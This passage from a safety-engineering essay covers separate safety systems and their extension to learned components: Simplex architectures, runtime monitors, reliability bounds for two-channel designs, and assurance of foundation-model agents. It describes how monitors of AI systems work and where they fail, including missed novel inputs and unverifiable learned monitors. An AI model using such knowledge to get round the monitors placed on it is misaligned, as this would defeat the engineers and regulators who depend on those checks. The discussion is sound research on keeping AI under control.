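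Separating the technological assurance case from the clinical ones saves work because the argument about the machine can be reused for each treatment. If that argument takes 200 claims and the argument about each of three treatments takes 100, three complete assurance cases would need 3 × (200 + 100) = 900 claims, while one technological case and three clinical cases would need 200 + 3 × 100 = 500. For a single treatment, both methods need 300 claims, and the separated version also needs some work to link the two parts.

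Deevy and colleagues "believe" the separation can significantly reduce the complexity of the argument, but their short paper does not measure the reduction. Their fuller version for the SAFECOMP safety conference, *Redesigning Medical Device Assurance* (2023), draws on the continuing development of the ultrasound system. It adds definitions for setting the boundary between the two cases and observations on how effective the approach is. Endovascular Today's *Arrayus' Focused Ultrasound System Approved in Canada for Uterine Fibroid Ablation* (2024) reports that the Canadian health regulator approved the machine after a first trial in patients, but approval alone cannot show whether two assurance cases were easier to write or review than one.

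The division into a clinical case and a technological case is modelled on nuclear separation, but the resemblance is limited. Darlington's shutdown system can do its job without the control system, whereas the clinical case is incomplete without the technological case. If the beam misses by 3 millimetres, the technological case covers the size of the miss, the clinical case covers the harm to nearby tissue, and somebody has to put the two together. This is closer to dividing software into modules, which Wassyng and colleagues had argued does not remove complexity. The division is still useful in practice. Because the clinical case refers to the technological case but not the reverse, reviewers can judge the machine once and need not reopen that judgement for each new treatment.

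### Devices that cannot simply stop

A heart pacemaker raises a different problem, because switching it off may kill the patient. Its critical function is the control loop itself. According to microkerneldude's *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!* (2020), a blog post by an advocate of the seL4 kernel, early pacemakers needed at most a few hundred lines of code for this loop. Doctors then wanted to adjust the device without surgery, which required a radio link, and the software grew to hundreds of thousands of lines. At the post's rule of thumb of one to five faults per thousand lines, 100,000 lines of radio software would contain 100 to 500 faults, and a 300-line control loop about one. The post recommends using a verified kernel to isolate the loop from the radio software. Separation still helps here, but it protects a function that has to keep running.

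Cars have the same difficulty, and their functions interact much more. Wassyng and colleagues report that manufacturers typically build self-contained units for active safety functions such as automatic braking, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and adaptive headlamps. They suggest that further isolation might help, though more cautiously than they do for radiation machines. They also acknowledge that braking and throttle have to be connected, and that functions may share processors and communication lines. If the cruise control is holding a car's speed when automatic braking begins, something must release the throttle. A one-way signal from the brakes that cuts engine power would preserve much of the separation.

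The lack of a reliable safe state is a more serious obstacle. A reactor can stay shut down, but a car is in danger if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway, and immediately so if it loses its steering at speed. Moving a car to a safer place requires working brakes, steering and sensors, so a safety system that handled the whole manoeuvre would need many of the control system's abilities.

False braking can also cause an accident. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), and the front car brakes hard for no reason. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car travels 45 metres before it starts to slow. It would need a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car. At Darlington, engineers could set a cautious limit and accept some lost electricity. A designer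 of automatic braking has to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. The system must distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow or a metal plate in the road, which takes more than comparing one reading with a fixed limit. Unlike a shutdown system, it may need to reverse its action when the danger passes.

The objection does not apply equally to every function. If a lane departure warning shuts down, the driver is no worse off than in a car without one, as long as the driver is not relying on it. Adaptive headlamps can return to an ordinary dipped beam. A small separate system could enforce simple fallbacks like these. Automatic braking and steering are harder because both action and inaction can be dangerous.

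ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, does not require separate hardware. Functions of different criticality may share a processor if the developer shows that a fault in the less critical one cannot make the other violate its safety requirements. The developer must consider shared memory, processor time and data exchange. If the developer does not show this independence, the less critical software must meet the stricter standard too, as under the nuclear rule for shared computers.

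Vehicle design has moved away from a separate box for each function, towards a few powerful computers. BMW's iX3, presented in September 2025, has four central computers. One manages both the drive and the brakes, which Wassyng and colleagues singled out as hard to isolate. Entertainment and automated driving run on others, so the design keeps some separation between groups of functions. Separate networks offer limited protection against an attacker. As microkerneldude points out, cars often keep critical controls on a different network from entertainment, but gateways connect the two, so someone who breaks into one can reach the other.

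## Can a simple separate safety system contain a learned component?

In the 2012 chapter, Wassyng and colleagues briefly consider adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while they run. They want designers to keep the safety functions separate from the parts that adapt, but they accept that complete separation may be impossible. They do not discuss machine learning in the chapter, but other researchers have applied the same idea to learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification.

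Darlington's verifiers compared code with a precise statement of what it had to do. Nobody can write such a statement for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can specify which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian. But if a small separate system can keep a vehicle or plant safe whatever the network does, engineers may not need to verify the network.

### The Simplex architecture

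The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. An untrusted high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to the backup when the machine gets close to danger. Designers first used Simplex to try out new controllers safely on working equipment.

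Once Darlington's shutdown system has dropped its rods, the reactor can stay shut down, but a Simplex backup may have to keep controlling the machine after it takes over. This makes Simplex useful for machines that cannot simply stop, but it gives the backup a harder job, and the monitor must switch while the backup can still recover. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos write in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) that how much a Simplex-style fallback contributes to safety depends on what the monitor covers, how fast it switches, what the fallback can do, and how independent the parts are.

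In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design with neural networks on two real machines. On each machine, the network and the safety software shared one computer, separated by a hypervisor, which divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. This separates them logically but lacks the physical isolation that Wassyng and colleagues prefer.

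The first machine was a pendulum whose pole turns freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The task was to keep the pole balanced upright. The main controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, and the backup was a standard linear controller. Every two milliseconds the monitor calculated an instability index,

index = xᵀPx

where x lists the angles of the pole and the arm and the speeds at which they are changing. The researchers chose the matrix P so that, by their estimate, the backup could recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switched to the backup when the index reached 1, and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. It also switched if the network's output arrived late.

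Suppose, for example, that only the pole's tilt matters and the backup can recover from any tilt below 10 degrees. The index is then (tilt/10)². The network keeps control at 9 degrees, where the index is 0.81, and loses it at 10. It regains control only when the tilt falls below about 3.2 degrees. This gap prevents rapid switching between the network and the backup, as the hysteresis does in Darlington's function tables.

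In the run that Nesti and colleagues describe, the network drove the pole towards instability after a strong push. The monitor switched control to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. The slowest exchange between the two halves of the computer took 3.98 milliseconds, barely within the 4-millisecond control cycle. The guarantee is incomplete because one bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Checking the predicted next state would prevent this, but the researchers omitted that check to save computing time. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the recoverable states, and the problem never arose in their experiments.

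The second machine was a rover that had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Its network set the rover's speed and direction using three distances measured by lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second if an obstacle was in the outer zone, and to 1 metre a second if one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a human operator allowed it to continue.

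The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at about 3 metres a second, and it avoided a collision. When they threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor ordered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated a cyber-attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover finished the course.

These are individual runs with very small networks, and Nesti and colleagues give no success rates. The rover's safety software also ran on Linux and a robotics framework, which the researchers found complicated and sometimes unpredictable. Verifying all that software to Darlington's standard would be a much larger job than verifying a 40,000-line shutdown system. The rover shows that switching can work, but its safety side was not simple in Wassyng and colleagues' sense.

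### Obstacles on the road

Sha and others later applied Simplex to perception in cars. In their Perception Simplex, a learned system drives, and a separate safety layer searches lidar data for obstacles using a geometric algorithm that involves no learning. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. Engineers can prove that the algorithm will detect any obstacle that satisfies

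y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

This formula also limits the car's speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the proof covers an obstacle half a metre high only within 30 metres. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs that distance to stop from about 19 metres per second (68 kilometres an hour), ignoring any delay before the brakes act. Above that speed, the safety layer might detect the obstacle too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

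Perception Simplex often brakes needlessly because the safety layer does not know where the lanes are. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, therefore let it use the learned system's lane detection. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles farther away. The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with a stationary obstacle that they forced the learned system to miss. They ran each combination ten times:

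| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes finished | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 runs | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane detection | None | 7 of 10 runs | 15.1 seconds |

Neither protected system finished the route when the obstacle was in the car's lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In another simulator, the researchers sent the obstacle's position from the safety layer to a planning program, which could then steer around it. The car finished 29 of 39 runs.

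The improvement comes from weakening the separation, since the safety layer now depends on an unverified output. Bansal and colleagues prove that their original guarantee still holds, but it covers only cases where only obstacle detection is faulty. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, much as it would be with faulty brakes.

Their formulas also give the probability of an unsafe plan when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe plan is then f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned system alone, f₁ for Perception Simplex, and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, these are 55, 10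 and 32.5 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that is true only if f₂f₃ is small or the two faults rarely coincide. In their test, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles, so a confusing scene could plausibly cause both faults. Their guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It can extend to vehicles moving away from the car, but not to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

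### The reliability of a complex and a simple channel

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby offer a way to estimate how much a simple safety system adds. Their model, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), pairs a complex channel with a simple one. A demand is an occasion on which at least one channel must act to prevent harm. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could make it fail on a demand. Then

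probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p × q.

If the complex channel fails on one demand in a thousand, and the simple channel has a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001). The true figure may be lower, because even an imperfect channel usually handles most demands correctly.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be wrong, because the same demand may be difficult for both. Fog, for example, can defeat a camera and a lidar together. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the simple channel's probability of imperfection, which is the probability that it has a fault. Whether it has a fault does not depend on which demand comes next. Once p and q are known, learning that the simple channel has a fault therefore does not change the probability that the complex channel will fail on the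 next demand, so p and q can be multiplied.

Assessors have to estimate p and q, and one mistake can affect both estimates. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that both channels rest on the same wrong requirement, and that both fail if they do. The bound then rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 0.00101, roughly a hundred times the original 0.00001.

Assessors must calculate the risk of false alarms separately, because a correct complex channel cannot prevent the simple channel from causing a needless stop. They must estimate how likely the simple channel is to have a fault that causes false alarms, and how often that fault would cause one. This matters most where a needless intervention is itself dangerous, as with sudden braking on a motorway.

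The model is useful for learned components because it limits how much the safety estimate depends on them. If unfamiliar conditions raise the learned channel's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the bound rises to 0.001. Even if the learned channel fails every time, the bound is 0.01. But q can credibly be as low as 0.01 only if engineers can verify the simple channel almost completely. A learned monitor will almost certainly get some input wrong, so its q is close to 1, and the bound is only slightly lower than the failure probability of the complex channel alone. Such a monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers cannot use this formula to estimate how many.

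### When the monitor needs learned perception

The main objection to extending the principle is that some dangers can't be measured as directly as the pressure, temperature and neutron levels that a shutdown system monitors. No gauge measures whether a child is about to run into the road. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to perceive its surroundings. The guard would then no longer be simple enough to verify fully, and keeping it that simple was the reason for separating it.

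The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why adding more learned detectors does not solve the problem. It recommends that each learned component have a detector for novel inputs, and that the system also detect when it has left its operating domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. These detectors make errors too. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may treat an object that is new in some other respect as familiar. One system for telling bears from dogs had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Engineers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they already know about, and cannot check before deployment whether future ones will be similar.

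Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should assure the whole system around the AI. Their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommends treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside. If a guard needs AI, it should differ from the system it checks, and there should be several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. They also want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Showing this requires good evidence about at least some learned components, and their approach is meant to avoid needing such evidence as far as possible.

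*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) expresses "little doubt" that diversity increases reliability, but says it is very difficult to measure by how much, or to show that it helps in a particular case. A second, different network may therefore make a car safer without giving a regulator a reliable figure for the improvement.

Designers can also reduce what the monitor has to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a reactor's safety system does not model everything in the core, because a few measurements are enough. A fence around a robot's working area similarly removes the need to recognise people who might walk in.

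Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that using AI safely often does not require the AI itself to be safe. In their example, a car uses AI for smooth adaptive cruise control, while a separate system avoids collisions using lidar or radar and simple rules. Another simple system keeps the car in its lane by following a cable buried in the road. Laying the cable would require rebuilding many roads, and false braking and moving obstacles would be problems for the lidar rules. They concede that AI may be the only realistic option in some cases, such as autonomous driving.

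Their argument is stronger for plants that already have an independent safety system. Engineers can add an AI controller, keep the old control logic as a backup, and install a monitor to choose between them. For the safety case, they have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system. The AI can even keep learning, because the safety case does not depend on how the AI works.

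Without an independent safety system, the monitor and the old control logic must keep the plant safe by themselves. Engineers have to show that the monitor will switch to the old logic in time, that this logic can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make it fail. Whether this is possible depends largely on how quickly the plant can become dangerous.

The AI's errors in the first arrangement affect safety as well as reliability, because no safety system is perfect. Winther and Fredriksen treat these errors as a problem of reliability only, because the safety system still prevents accidents. But if the safety system fails on one demand in a thousand and an AI controller creates a dangerous condition once a month, an accident happens about once every 83 years. In the earlier example, with one such condition a decade, an accident happens about once every 10,000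 years. The monitor and old control logic therefore contribute to safety by helping to keep dangerous conditions rare.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has published a more cautious assessment, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Adelard, a consultancy that Bloomfield co-founded, wrote it for the regulator, so it is not a statement of the regulator's own policy. It examines three kinds of monitor:

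- An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in suitable conditions. This can be difficult even for something as ordinary as lighting. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data.
- A health monitor uses signals from inside the AI, such as its stated confidence. Adelard warns against treating these as probabilities.
- A behaviour monitor keeps the AI's outputs within safe bounds. Tighter bounds are easier to enforce, but they also remove some of the benefit of using AI.

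Adelard adds that some AI systems may need another AI system to monitor them effectively. It also expects the fallback to be a human in most cases, because a plant would use conventional software if that software could do the AI's job. This reasoning underestimates simple backups, which only have to keep the machine safe. The rover's backup could slow the rover and stop it, although it could not navigate the corridor. A human fallback suits plants that change slowly or have a safe state in which to wait for the operator, but nobody could take over the pendulum within four milliseconds.

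Unless engineers find much better ways to assure AI, Adelard expects them to limit fully autonomous AI to uses where every possible behaviour is safe. These would be uses with no safety significance, or ones with external constraints, such as a robot confined to an enclosed space.

### General-purpose AI

Bloomfield and Rushby extend their argument to systems built mainly from large language models. They maintain that further training and careful prompts cannot remove every rare defect, so these systems need external checks. Conventional software can check some outputs, such as mathematical proofs. For many other tasks, the checker will need AI as well.

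General-purpose agents, which can carry out almost any task a person does on a computer, are harder to check because nobody can fully specify correct behaviour for them. A monitor that looks only for malfunctions would also miss harm that an agent may cause while working as intended, for instance by helping an attacker find software vulnerabilities.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, which are large models trained for many purposes. These models would help interpret the surroundings and plan, but would not control the machine directly. A monitor would check the learned controller and switch to a verified one if it detected unsafe behaviour. The paper is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors can carry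 over into the description of the world on which the checks depend.

A monitor can compare a vehicle's speed and distances with limits, but the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know where others will use it, so cannot list the hazards or set such limits in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend working through representative applications in detail. They leave much of the hazard analysis to the developers of each application.
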